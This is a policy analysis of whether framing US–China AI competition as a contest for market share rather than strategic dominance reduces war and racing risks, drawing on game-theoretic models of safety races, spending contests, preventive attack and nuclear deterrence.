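# Market share or strategic advantage: how the framing of US–China AI competition affects stability

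## The two framings and the argument that one is safer

American and Chinese companies build most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and American officials and executives routinely call the competition between the two countries a race. Some mean a contest for customers, in which the country whose chips and models most of the world uses is ahead. Others mean something closer to the race for the atomic bomb, in which the first country to build a powerful enough system could dominate the other permanently. A number of analysts think the commercial framing is less dangerous for two nuclear-armed states to hold. That is plausible, but it rests on several assumptions, some of them doubtful.

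People interpret the same event differently depending on how they view AI competition. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before it answers. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that OpenAI had released its first such model only four months earlier. Someone who thinks of AI as a market sees a rival product that may take customers from American firms, which can respond by cutting their prices or releasing something better. Someone who expects a decisive breakthrough sees that the American lead has shrunk to months and that China might reach the breakthrough first. Someone worried about the technology itself sees that R1 was openly released, so criminals can download it as easily as anyone else, which is a problem for Beijing as much as for Washington.

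Actual reactions fit the two framings less neatly. David Sacks, then the White House's chief AI adviser, took R1 as proof that the race was "very competitive" and that Trump had been right to revoke President Biden's executive order on AI, according to Transformer's May 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Sacks was talking about competition between companies, and he used it to argue for lighter regulation.

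### The terms

In the *market-share framing*, AI competition is a contest over whose chips, models and applications the world uses. In the *strategic-advantage framing*, it is a race to a capability that would give one state lasting military or political dominance. In the *shared-risk framing*, which is compatible with either of the others, advanced AI is a danger to both states that they have reason to manage together. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, summed up the market-share framing in September 2025 when he said "the metric is market share", according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). He meant a share of the *AI stack*, the chips, data centres, models and applications that an AI service depends on.

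*In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (Leicht, 2025), an essay in the magazine AI Frontiers, draws a similar line between military and economic victory. A government that expects advanced AI to decide wars will try to build it first, guard it closely and keep chips away from any third country that might pass them on. A government that wants economic victory treats AI more like oil than like nuclear weapons. It gains money and influence by selling, so *export controls* (government limits on selling goods such as advanced chips abroad) work against it. Leicht also describes a hybrid, in which a state sells AI to its friends on terms that shut the rival out. The distinction concerns goals and leaves open how long a victory would last. A country that supplied most of the world's AI could still pressure its customers, as Leicht notes large oil producers have done.

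Much of the disagreement turns on how capable AI becomes. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as people do. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than people, perhaps as far ahead of us as we are of frogs, in the comparison that Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, offer. (Since September 2026 the White House has also preferred "superintelligence" as a name for AI in general, a much looser use.)

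The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term *decisive strategic advantage* in 2014 for a lead large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". That is a very high bar. In a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz notes that the United States failed to get its way in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being far stronger than its opponents. Advocates of racing often describe a smaller advantage. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority". The strategic-advantage framing also covers these smaller advantages, provided they would last.

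*Strategic stability*, a term from nuclear strategy, means that neither rival has a strong incentive to strike first or to rush a build-up of arms. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), the only formal agreement on it to date is a 1990 joint statement by the United States and the Soviet Union, which sought to remove the incentive for a first nuclear strike by favouring weapons that could survive one. Strategic stability includes *crisis stability*, which concerns striking first during a confrontation, and *arms-race stability*, which concerns building up quickly in peacetime. Two states can have the first without the second if, for example, they have no thought of attacking each other over AI but still build it as fast as they can, dropping precautions on the way.

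Instability has two familiar sources. One is the temptation to launch a *preventive attack* to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. The other is the *security dilemma*, in which steps one state takes for its own safety look threatening to another and provoke a response.

### Who makes the argument

The officials who took up the market-share framing defended it as the way to win. Krishnan justified it on grounds of economic dominance and national security. Sacks, in an August 2025 post reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), praised competition among AI companies partly because it "helps America win the AI race". Neither made an argument about the risk of war.

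The argument that competing for market share is safer comes mainly from analysts, most of whom warn against a race for dominance without arguing that a race for customers would be safer. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, written for the research organisation RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) see serious security risks for the United States in an all-out race driven by the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in the Cairo Review, the analyst Paul Triolo argues that the belief that whoever reaches AGI first wins raises the risk of conflict, possibly over Taiwan.

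Leicht comes closest to stating the other half of the argument outright, writing that a world in which both powers treated AI as something to sell "might be the least volatile and the most stable". This is one hedged sentence in an essay about middle powers, the advanced economies that do not build leading AI systems of their own. Leicht's reason is that AI would spread fairly evenly, but we can infer little about first strikes from that. Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States can seek a general technological lead over China without racing to superintelligence. Arbel and Tokson add that ordinary commercial pressure leaves companies more room for safety.

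No single author appears to set out the whole argument. Assembled from several, it has four steps:

1. The way officials describe the competition influences what they do. Research on race language tests this, and so does the record of what governments did after their language changed.
2. Rivals can divide a market and win back lost customers, whereas dominance belongs to one side and lasts. Formal models bear on this, along with past rivalries over markets and the trade in chips and models.
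3. A state that faces a smaller and reversible loss has less reason to strike first, to sabotage its rival or to cut safety work. The evidence lies in models of preventive attack, in analysis of nuclear deterrence and in the history of arms races.
4. The rival sees the framing and believes it. Chinese statements and conduct, set beside American ones, are the test.

### How strong each step looks

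The claim that words shape policy is plausible but hard to demonstrate. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing argues that talk of a race is "not merely rhetorical" because it changes how policymakers and publics in both countries understand the relationship. Xiao was writing about relations as a whole, not only about AI policy. Transformer describes a more concrete case. Under Biden, officials who feared that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance tried to slow China by restricting its access to advanced chips. Under Trump, several officials and advisers rejected the premise that AGI was near, which removed much of the reason for withholding chips. Winning came to mean exporting American technology as widely as possible.

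The sequence fits the first step, but it does not show that the framing caused the reversal. Nvidia, which wanted to sell its chips abroad, had given a million dollars to Trump's inauguration fund, so the framing may have followed the commercial interest. The phrase "race with China" was also used to justify both the old policy and the new one, so if framing matters, the part that matters is probably the supposed goal of the race.

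The claim that rivals can share a market also needs qualifying. Market shares add up to 100 per cent, and a government that cares about *relative gains* (whether its rival gained more, regardless of its own gains) may see every lost customer as a defeat. A market is still different because a 40 per cent share is worth having and can change the next year. AI has mostly looked like this so far. Arbel and Tokson find few of the network effects that would let a first mover keep its customers. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, a 2026 essay for the Asia Society, notes that the most used model in the programming tool Cursor changed nearly every month in 2025.

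The most serious challenge to this step is *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report by the economist Tobias Sytsma (2026), which simulated two economies competing with AGI under a very wide range of assumptions. In some runs, imitation and the friction of moving capital wore down the early lead. In others, a modest lead compounded until the follower could no longer catch up, even without AI that rapidly improves itself. Either improving a country's AI with data from its heavy use or spending the proceeds on more hardware was enough. In those runs, market share leads to dominance, and most of the contrast between the two framings disappears.

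Sytsma's model assumes that AGI can fully replace human labour and that nobody loses control of it, so its result is a possibility rather than a forecast. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang share the worry. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they treat bids for economic dominance as destabilising, along with bids for military dominance.

Katzke and Futerman give the clearest explanation of the incentive to attack. If a state believed that its rival's superintelligence would destroy its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, it might prefer a limited attack on data centres or chip factories to waiting, even at the risk of a wider war. If AI instead spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, other states could roughly keep pace and would not have this motive. In formal models, whether an attack is worthwhile also depends on further conditions.

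A calmer framing can do less to reduce the risk of an attack if an attack was already unlikely. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. If they are right that an attack is otherwise unlikely, most of the benefit of the market-share framing would have to come from slower build-ups and better safety work.

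The argument that the market framing is safer is weakest on safety work. Arbel and Tokson expect companies under normal commercial pressure to take the time to test their systems, if only to avoid liability. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) blames arms-race talk for the sacrifice of domestic AI rules, which also supports the argument. But a company afraid of losing customers has reasons to hurry too. Rendall and colleagues warn that market competition, as well as an arms race, could lead programmers to loosen restraints, and Sacks's response to R1 used commercial rivalry as an argument against rules. Sytsma's simulations raise another problem, because in them the follower gains most by acting while the gap is still small. Acting need not mean attacking, but a country that thought it was in that kind of market would have little reason to be patient.

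A rival may see a bid for strategic advantage in a policy that others see as competition for market share. Leicht read the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 as a blueprint for competing over market share, but its opening line describes a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai that summer said the line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. In making the case for selling chips to China, Krishnan argued that sales would deprive Chinese firms such as Huawei of revenue and so slow their technical progress. A Chinese official who heard this could reasonably conclude that Washington was still trying to hold China back, only by other means.

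A government cannot choose one framing for the whole relationship. Graylin suggests that the commercial side resembles a repeated stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best by working together and will do so if each trusts the other. The national security side is closer to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player is tempted to take advantage of the other in each round. Persuading Beijing that American firms want customers would do little to change the security game.

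### What AI can do, what leaders believe and what they say

Arguments about framing often conflate what AI can deliver, what leaders believe it can deliver, and what they say in public. Changing what leaders say may not change what they believe or what AI can deliver.

How much of an advantage AI can give a country depends partly on how fast it improves. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, by Scott Alexander, contrasts stealth bombers with nuclear weapons. When the United States built stealth bombers, its enemies had slightly worse planes, but when it built nuclear weapons, they had nothing comparable. AI would resemble nuclear weapons if it learned to improve itself so fast that a six-month lead became an enormous one overnight, which Alexander thought unlikely with the methods of the time. Sacks's market view rested on a similar judgement. His August 2025 post, which New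 Savanna's *David Sacks on the current state of AI* (2025) also carries, argued that no such take-off was happening, since the leading models had similar scores and kept overtaking one another, though he allowed that this might not continue. By October 2026, Rendall and colleagues thought the early stages of self-reinforcing improvement were arguably visible, given how much AI engineering now depends on AI coding agents. If so, the technical case for the market-share framing is getting weaker.

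But governments act on their beliefs, which can be wrong. Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a state quick to attack in a crisis. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise argues that the danger lies in what either country *thinks* about the other's progress. Mateusz considers the case in which the United States races for AI that would give it a decisive advantage, even though such AI is out of reach. Both countries could then end up better armed but no safer, in something like the Cold War stand-off.

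The two states' beliefs about each other matter as well as their beliefs about AI. Sam Roggeveen argues in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* that whether AI counts as a race depends partly on whether the two states think they are in an existential struggle, like the Second World War, or a contest for advantage, like the Cold War.

Public language is the easiest of the three to change and the least reliable guide to the others. A leader can talk about customers while preparing for dominance, or talk about dominance to win a budget without expecting to achieve it. Governments also don't build most AI systems themselves. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #132 Part 2* (2025), argued that neither government was racing to AGI but that the AI companies would pursue it regardless. Washington could therefore sincerely adopt the market-share framing while American companies kept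 trying to build the systems Beijing would have most reason to fear.

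## Formal models of races, shares and preventive attack

Game theory shows what determines whether competing for market share is safer than racing for dominance, but it cannot settle the question. The models below cover three dangers: rivals may drop precautions to win, spend ever more on the contest, or attack before the other side becomes too strong. The models' implications sometimes conflict. For example, a narrow gap between two countries removes the main reason to attack but gives both more reason to drop precautions.

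### Dropping precautions to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that hits every team.

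A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A larger μ makes skill matter more relative to recklessness. If μ is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one by dropping its precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *d* raises its chance of winning by *d*/μ. Each extra win is worth *s* × *e*, the difference between winning and letting a rival win. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it *d*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance at

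*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and the greatest possible enmity, each team chooses *s* = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, both teams take every precaution.

Knowledge changes the result. A team that knows only its own capability chooses *s* = *c* / (*e*(*n* − 1) + 1), so weak teams take the biggest risks. If every capability is public, the strongest team wins and sets *s* equal to its lead over the second team divided by *e*. Both formulas also stop at 1. For two teams with μ = 1, they imply the following chances of disaster:

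| Enmity (*e*) | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 47% | 23% |

The market-share framing corresponds to low enmity. A country that loses a competition for customers can still buy the winner's AI and grow richer by using it, so a rival's win is disappointing but not catastrophic. Lower enmity means less risk in every column, which is probably the best formal support for the claim that the market framing is safer.

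Goodwill alone doesn't eliminate the risk, though. When teams know only their own capabilities, the risk falls no lower than one in three as enmity approaches zero. A team that took every precaution would lose to a less careful one and then have to bear the consequences.

Adding more teams can also cancel out the benefit of lower enmity. Five teams with an enmity of 0.5 and no knowledge of capabilities face a 60 per cent chance of disaster, which is higher than the chance for two teams that hate each other. A commercial contest might well lower enmity while drawing in more competitors.

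Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that information could do harm. A team that knows a rival is just behind has a strong reason to skimp on safety, but a team that has no information can't tell whether skimping would help. Companies that sell AI reveal a good deal about what it can do, so a market probably resembles the right-hand column of the table more than the left. When enmity is low, the risk in the right-hand column is lower than in the middle one.

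The gap between rivals matters for the same reason. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), which models developers buying computing power, subsidies that bring rivals closer together lead them to take fewer precautions if precautions greatly reduce performance. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models states deploying risky technologies, has a more hopeful result. If the competitors are only moderately adversarial, the one that is behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

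The race model assumes a finish line. Someone who thinks of AI as an ordinary market would object that nobody wins a market once and for all, so the model describes only the strategic-advantage framing. A model of shares is needed to see whether removing the finish line makes the contest calmer.

### How much rivals spend on a share

The standard tool is the Tullock contest, which takes its name from the economist Gordon Tullock. Two rivals compete for a prize worth *V*. One spends *x* and the other *y*, and neither gets its money back. The first wins with probability

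*x*^*r* / (*x*^*r* + *y*^*r*).

The exponent *r* is decisiveness, or how strongly a lead in effort affects the chance of winning. A rival that puts in twice as much effort as its opponent is twice as likely as that opponent to win when *r* = 1, and four times as likely when *r* = 2.

The first rival chooses *x* to maximise its chance of winning times *V*, minus *x*. It stops when one more unit of spending brings in exactly one more unit of expected prize:

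*V* × *r* × *x*^(*r* − 1) × *y*^*r* / (*x*^*r* + *y*^*r*)² = 1.

Equal rivals spend equal amounts, and setting *y* = *x* reduces this to *x* = *rV*/4. With a prize of 100, each spends 25 at *r* = 1 and 50 at *r* = 2. In the second case the two together burn up the whole value of the prize. (Above *r* = 2 the formula no longer applies, because each would do better to spend nothing.)

If the rivals divide the prize instead, one that would have had a 60 per cent chance of winning 100 gets 60 for certain. A risk-neutral rival, meaning one that cares only about the average result, values the two equally and so spends the same amount in either case. For example, at *r* = 1, a country whose rival spends 25 can expect to net 25 by matching it, but only about 23 by spending either 16 or 36. These figures are the same whether the formula gives the country's market share or its chance of winning the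 whole prize.

So rivals' ability to share a market does not by itself make the contest calmer. A government that dreads total defeat may well prefer sharing the market, and may behave differently as a result, but the cause would then be its attitude to risk.

Three changes do affect spending. One is a smaller difference between winning and losing. If each country is sure of 30 out of the 100 whatever it spends, only 40 is left to fight over, and each spends 10 instead of 25. Leicht's comparison of AI with oil suggests something of this kind, since a country with some customers of its own and access to foreign AI is never left with nothing. Lower decisiveness also reduces spending. An extra billion gains less in a market where customers stay put, or want different things from different suppliers, than in a race that the faster side always wins.

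The third is how much each side cares about relative gains. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) represents a state's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures rivalry. If two countries divide a market worth *V* and each likewise subtracts ψ times the other's share from its own, every unit won counts for 1 + ψ, and equal rivals each spend *r*(1 + ψ)*V*/4. With *V* = 100, *r* = 1 and ψ = 1, each spends 50, as much as in a contest twice as decisive (*r* = 2) with no concern for relative gains (ψ = 0). A strong concern for relative gains can therefore undo much of the benefit of the market-share framing.

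Competition in markets also repeats over many years. In ten yearly contests for a prize of 10, each side spends 2.5 a year, or 25 in all, the same as in a single contest for a prize of 100. But a side that loses one year can compete again the next, which matters more for the temptation to attack than for total spending. It is unclear whether AI markets have low decisiveness. If customers can switch easily, a slightly better model may win most of them for a month, so each month's contest could be highly decisive even though the prize is small.

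The Tullock contest leaves out safety. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, put the two together. Two states trade safety for speed, as the teams of Armstrong and colleagues do, but a higher score no longer guarantees victory. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, the first state wins with probability

exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)),

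where *m* is decisiveness. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as *m* grows the higher score becomes certain to win. If states do not know each other's capabilities, a more decisive race is always riskier, except where the risk is zero. If capabilities are public, a very decisive race is riskier than one in which effort hardly matters.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also qualify the warning about information. In their model, public knowledge of capabilities makes a highly decisive race more dangerous than private knowledge does, but it makes a less decisive race safer, because states that find they are far apart in capability compete less. If AI competition is more like competition for market share than a decisive race, openness about progress may be good.

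Their historical evidence is only suggestive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. As success looked more certain, American scientists began to conceal their findings, and spending on the Manhattan Project rose to 0.4 per cent of American GDP by 1944. But publication measures openness, not safety. Europe was also at war by then, which could explain the secrecy even if the race seemed no more decisive than before.

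*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a model to show how dangerous a race can be when the competitors want only commercial success. In the model, three AI companies each choose how much of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. If they survive, one wins a commercial prize, and each year of head start multiplies a company's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. The race starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

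The racing companies take 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set their pace to maximise their joint profits, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6 per cent. Gan also calculates how much an extra month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard (roughly, the monthly risks added up) before a company will accept it. The required reduction is 0.25 per cent under a common rule and 8.3 per cent in a race. Of that 8.3 per cent, the prize accounts for 7.5, each company's counting only a third of the danger it creates accounts for 0.5, and ordinary impatience accounts for 0.25.

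As in the Tullock contest, the chance of catastrophe depends heavily on the prize and on how decisive the contest is. Making the contest half as decisive lowers the chance from 75 to 49 per cent. Halving the prize's share of what the companies stand to gain has about the same effect. If speed earned no prize, the chance would be 12 per cent.

Gan's figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the decisiveness of the contest so that racing companies would devote half their computing power to research. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25 per cent, the prize explains much less of the difference between racing and a common rule. The companies in the model also earn nothing from customers during the race, although that income is a large part of what distinguishes a market from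 a race. Even so, Gan's result is a serious problem for the view that commercial motives are enough to make AI development careful.

### Attacking before the rival grows stronger

Models of safety races and spending contests do not include the option of attacking. The usual account of why a state might attack comes from the political scientists James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). War destroys things of value, so two states should normally be able to find a bargain that both prefer to fighting. Bargaining can still fail when one state is growing stronger. That state can promise to be generous later, but once it is strong it will have no reason to keep the promise. A declining state that foresees this may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

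In a two-period model, two states divide something worth 1 in each period. The second period stands for the whole future, so it counts three times as much as the first, and the total at stake is 4. The rising state would win a war today with probability *p*₁ = 0.5. If neither state attacks now, it would win a later war with probability *p*₂. A war settles the division permanently and reduces the declining state's payoff by *c* in each period.

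Let *c* = 0.05. For the declining state, war now is worth (1 − 0.5 − 0.05) × 4 = 1.8. If it waits, it can get at most 1 today, and later only what it could have won by fighting then, 1 − *p*₂ − *c*, because the rising state has no reason to offer more.

If the rival's chance rises only to 0.55, the later share is 0.40, and waiting is worth up to 1 + 3 × 0.40 = 2.2 to the declining state. The two states can then strike a bargain, because the declining state needs at least 0.6 today to make waiting worth 1.8, and the rival is better off conceding that than fighting. But if the rival's chance rises to 0.95, the later share is zero and waiting is worth at most 1.0, so the declining state attacks even if it is offered everything today.

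| Cost of war per period (*c*) | Rival's later chance (*p*₂) | War now | Waiting, at most | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 1.8 | 2.2 | Wait |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.8 | 1.0 | Attack |
| 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 1.15 | Wait |
| 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.4 | 1.0 | Wait |

When the cost of war is 0.40, the declining state waits in both cases. (In the last row, fighting later would leave it with a negative share, so it accepts a share of zero instead.) At the lower cost of war, it attacks if the rising state's later chance of winning is above about 0.68. If that chance is 0.95, it attacks when the cost of war is below 0.25 and waits when it is higher.

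In these terms, a government that adopts the market-share framing expects a shift like the one to 0.55, while one that adopts the strategic-advantage framing expects a shift like the one to 0.95. Whether an AI lead could move the odds that far is a separate question. The framing affects the decision only when the government expects fairly low losses from war. Two nuclear-armed states that expected any attack to end in nuclear war would be in the bottom rows of the table, where both framings lead to the same choice.

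The framing matters more if leaders believe they could keep the fighting limited. Katzke and Futerman suggest that the option of cyberattacks and conventional strikes may make an attack more likely, since the attacker could hope to avoid full-scale retaliation. In the example, an attacker with that hope would believe *c* is closer to 0.05 than to 0.40.

The example rests on strong assumptions. Both states know all the numbers, the shift will certainly happen, and the rising state can neither slow it down nor share the source of its strength. Both care only about average results. The example also assumes that an attack would stop the shift permanently, which is perhaps the least realistic assumption for AI. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a state could eliminate a rival's AI programme by cyberattack or by striking data centres. A strike that delayed the shift by only a year or two would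 be worth much less than 1.8.

They also note that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence (in the strict sense) as science fiction until they see it. That would lower the risk of an attack by keeping the expected shift small, though relying on it would be uncomfortable. However, they point out that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. Severe consequences make an attack less attractive, but leaders have sometimes been willing to risk them.

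Katzke and Futerman list three conditions, any of which could let a country race to superintelligence without much danger of being attacked. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence would mean, but then the country would have little reason to race. It might keep the project secret, but data centres, energy use and supply chains are hard to hide. Or its rivals might think they could win themselves, but that requires a very close race with no time to spare for safety.

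The models disagree about the last of these conditions. A close race helps prevent an attack because neither side expects the other to leap ahead, but it harms safety work because a small cut in precautions can decide who wins. Selling chips and AI models widely might narrow the gap between the two countries and so improve crisis stability while making arms-race stability worse. Low enmity would reduce the conflict between the two aims but not remove it.

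### States that can choose to hold back

In newer models, states can decide whether to race at all, and in some of them the strategic-advantage framing leads to restraint. Katzke and Futerman start from the premise used to justify racing, that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage. If so, losing control of it would be ruinous, and a race to build it could start a war. Two governments that understood this would both prefer that neither build it.

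In this model, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does better by holding back if the other holds back, and by racing if the other races. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state would do better by racing whatever the other did.

With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 11 per cent likely to do the same. Cooperation looks very easy here because mutual restraint is worth 10. If it were worth 3, a state would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that the other would hold back. Katzke and Futerman say that their argument holds even if states prefer restraint only mildly. The type of game would indeed be the same, but the states would need to trust each other much more.

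They also give an example in which a state races despite knowing the risks. Suppose Washington believes that if it builds superintelligence, it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it doesn't, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, leading either to loss of control or to Chinese dominance. If Washington regards those outcomes as equally bad, it builds. So the strategic-advantage framing can lead to either a race or a pact, depending on what each government believes the other will do.

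In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) work out how much the size of the winner's advantage matters. Two states each choose to pause or to race towards superintelligence. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, so *W*, the winner's advantage, plays the same role as enmity. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, which reduces both states' payoffs by *C*. They calculate how large *C* must be before pausing makes sense.

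Their formulas give two thresholds for equally capable states that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible. Each threshold is a level of harm from losing control, measured as a multiple of the benefit of a safe win. If the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), both states race when the harm is below about 1.6, and a state would pause even while its rival raced when the harm is above about 8.9. Between these thresholds the states are in a trust dilemma, where both racing and both pausing are stable. If *W* falls to 0.7, the thresholds fall to 0.8 and about 5.9.

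A smaller winner's advantage therefore makes restraint considerably easier, as the argument for the market-share framing would predict. A greater fear of losing control has the same effect, even if winning is worth just as much. The shared-risk framing could in principle achieve much of what people want from the market framing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that adding shared and cumulative risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

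*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) reaches similar conclusions with an even simpler model. The first country to develop AGI receives *A*, and the other receives *B* from adopting what the first has built. Countries are more likely to accelerate when the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk of hurrying. When the risk looks larger than the benefit, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. On the market view, *B* would be close to *A*, since buying AI would be nearly as good as inventing it. But the model assumes that exactly one country develops AGI, which is hard to reconcile with a market in which several suppliers overtake one another.

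Commercial openness could make a later agreement harder to keep. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that is six months behind and gets much of its knowledge from the leader. If both agree to pause, each needs time to detect and respond to any secret work by the other. At first, a follower that cheated would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so after two years the follower would need less than six months. In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months.

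A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Selling advanced chips to a rival, which the market-share framing recommends, could bring the rival closer to that parity. Gan's dates depend on assumed payoffs, so they should not be read as predictions. But the general finding that each country has less warning when the two are more equal seems robust.

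*The IAEA Solution* proposes a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the other side agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology. This bargain has a similar complication, because when the rewards of pre-eminence are high, it can prevent a race only at certain gaps in capability between the rivals.

### Whether a label changes the numbers

Every model here takes the stakes as given. Framing the competition as one for "market share" would make an attack or a reckless race less likely only if it changed enmity, the value of the prize, how decisive the prize is or the expected shift in power, or at least what leaders believe about them. None of the models shows that it would. Roussel and colleagues say that states act on their perceptions rather than on reality, but their model treats the harm from losing control as a fixed fact, and they leave differing beliefs about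 that danger for future work. Testing whether the choice of words affects people's judgements requires experiments.

A rival also has reason to discount the label, because a state seeking dominance could use it too. Katzke and Futerman count a public statement as a relatively weak form of commitment, in which a state that broke its word would lose some credibility. In their game, restraint becomes the best choice regardless of what the other side does only if that loss is worth more than 1, the full payoff a state gets from a mutual race.

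Public claims can affect a rival's behaviour, though not always as intended. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", apparently hoping that the Americans would give up the race. The United States sped up instead. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. But the US Air Force already believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so it is hard to say how much the boast contributed to the American speed-up.

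The opposite problem arises when a rival disregards a commercial label. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) points out that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have all won Pentagon contracts, with a ceiling of $200 million, so a Chinese analyst could reasonably see military potential in their products. It also quotes a finding that Chinese military researchers "consistently drew connections" between the abilities of Google DeepMind and those of the United States more broadly, even though DeepMind is a company and its AlphaGo system only played the board game Go.

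## Whether an AI lead could upset deterrence

A state has reason to launch a preventive attack only if it expects its rival to become much stronger. Between two nuclear powers, the rival would have to become able to escape retaliation, because a country whose cities are still exposed to nuclear attack cannot safely try to conquer a nuclear-armed state. If AI cannot remove that exposure, winning the AI race would not bring the dominance its advocates describe, and talk of dominance alarms the other side needlessly.

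The political scientist James Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to eliminate nuclear deterrence. His essay *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution* appeared in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume of papers commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He uses "AGI" for everything from current models to superintelligence so that his argument covers them all.

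Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 7 per cent of America's, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares war before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can therefore outbid the stronger one. So even if the compounding economic lead in some of Sytsma's simulations occurred, it would not by itself let the leader conquer or easily coerce a nuclear-armed follower.

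AI could still help a country win limited wars. Fearon expects early users of AI-driven targeting to be able to seize or hold territory that a nuclear-armed opponent values less than its own survival. But dominance would require either a first strike that left the opponent nothing to retaliate with or a nearly perfect defence.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

A disarming strike starts with finding every weapon the other side could use to retaliate. The attacker has to detect submarines at sea and missile launchers on roads, combine readings from many sensors to separate real targets from false ones, track all the real targets at once and destroy them almost simultaneously. AI could plausibly help with each step.

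Even a very high success rate against each launcher would not be enough. An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers would have only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all, if each outcome were independent. To be 95 per cent sure of destroying them all, it would need a success rate of about 99.95 per cent on each. Real failures would not be independent, since one wrong assumption could leave many launchers intact, and the attacker could not find the mistake by rehearsing. Fearon puts most weight on this last problem, because thousands of uncertain steps must go right the first time and nobody can test the whole operation.

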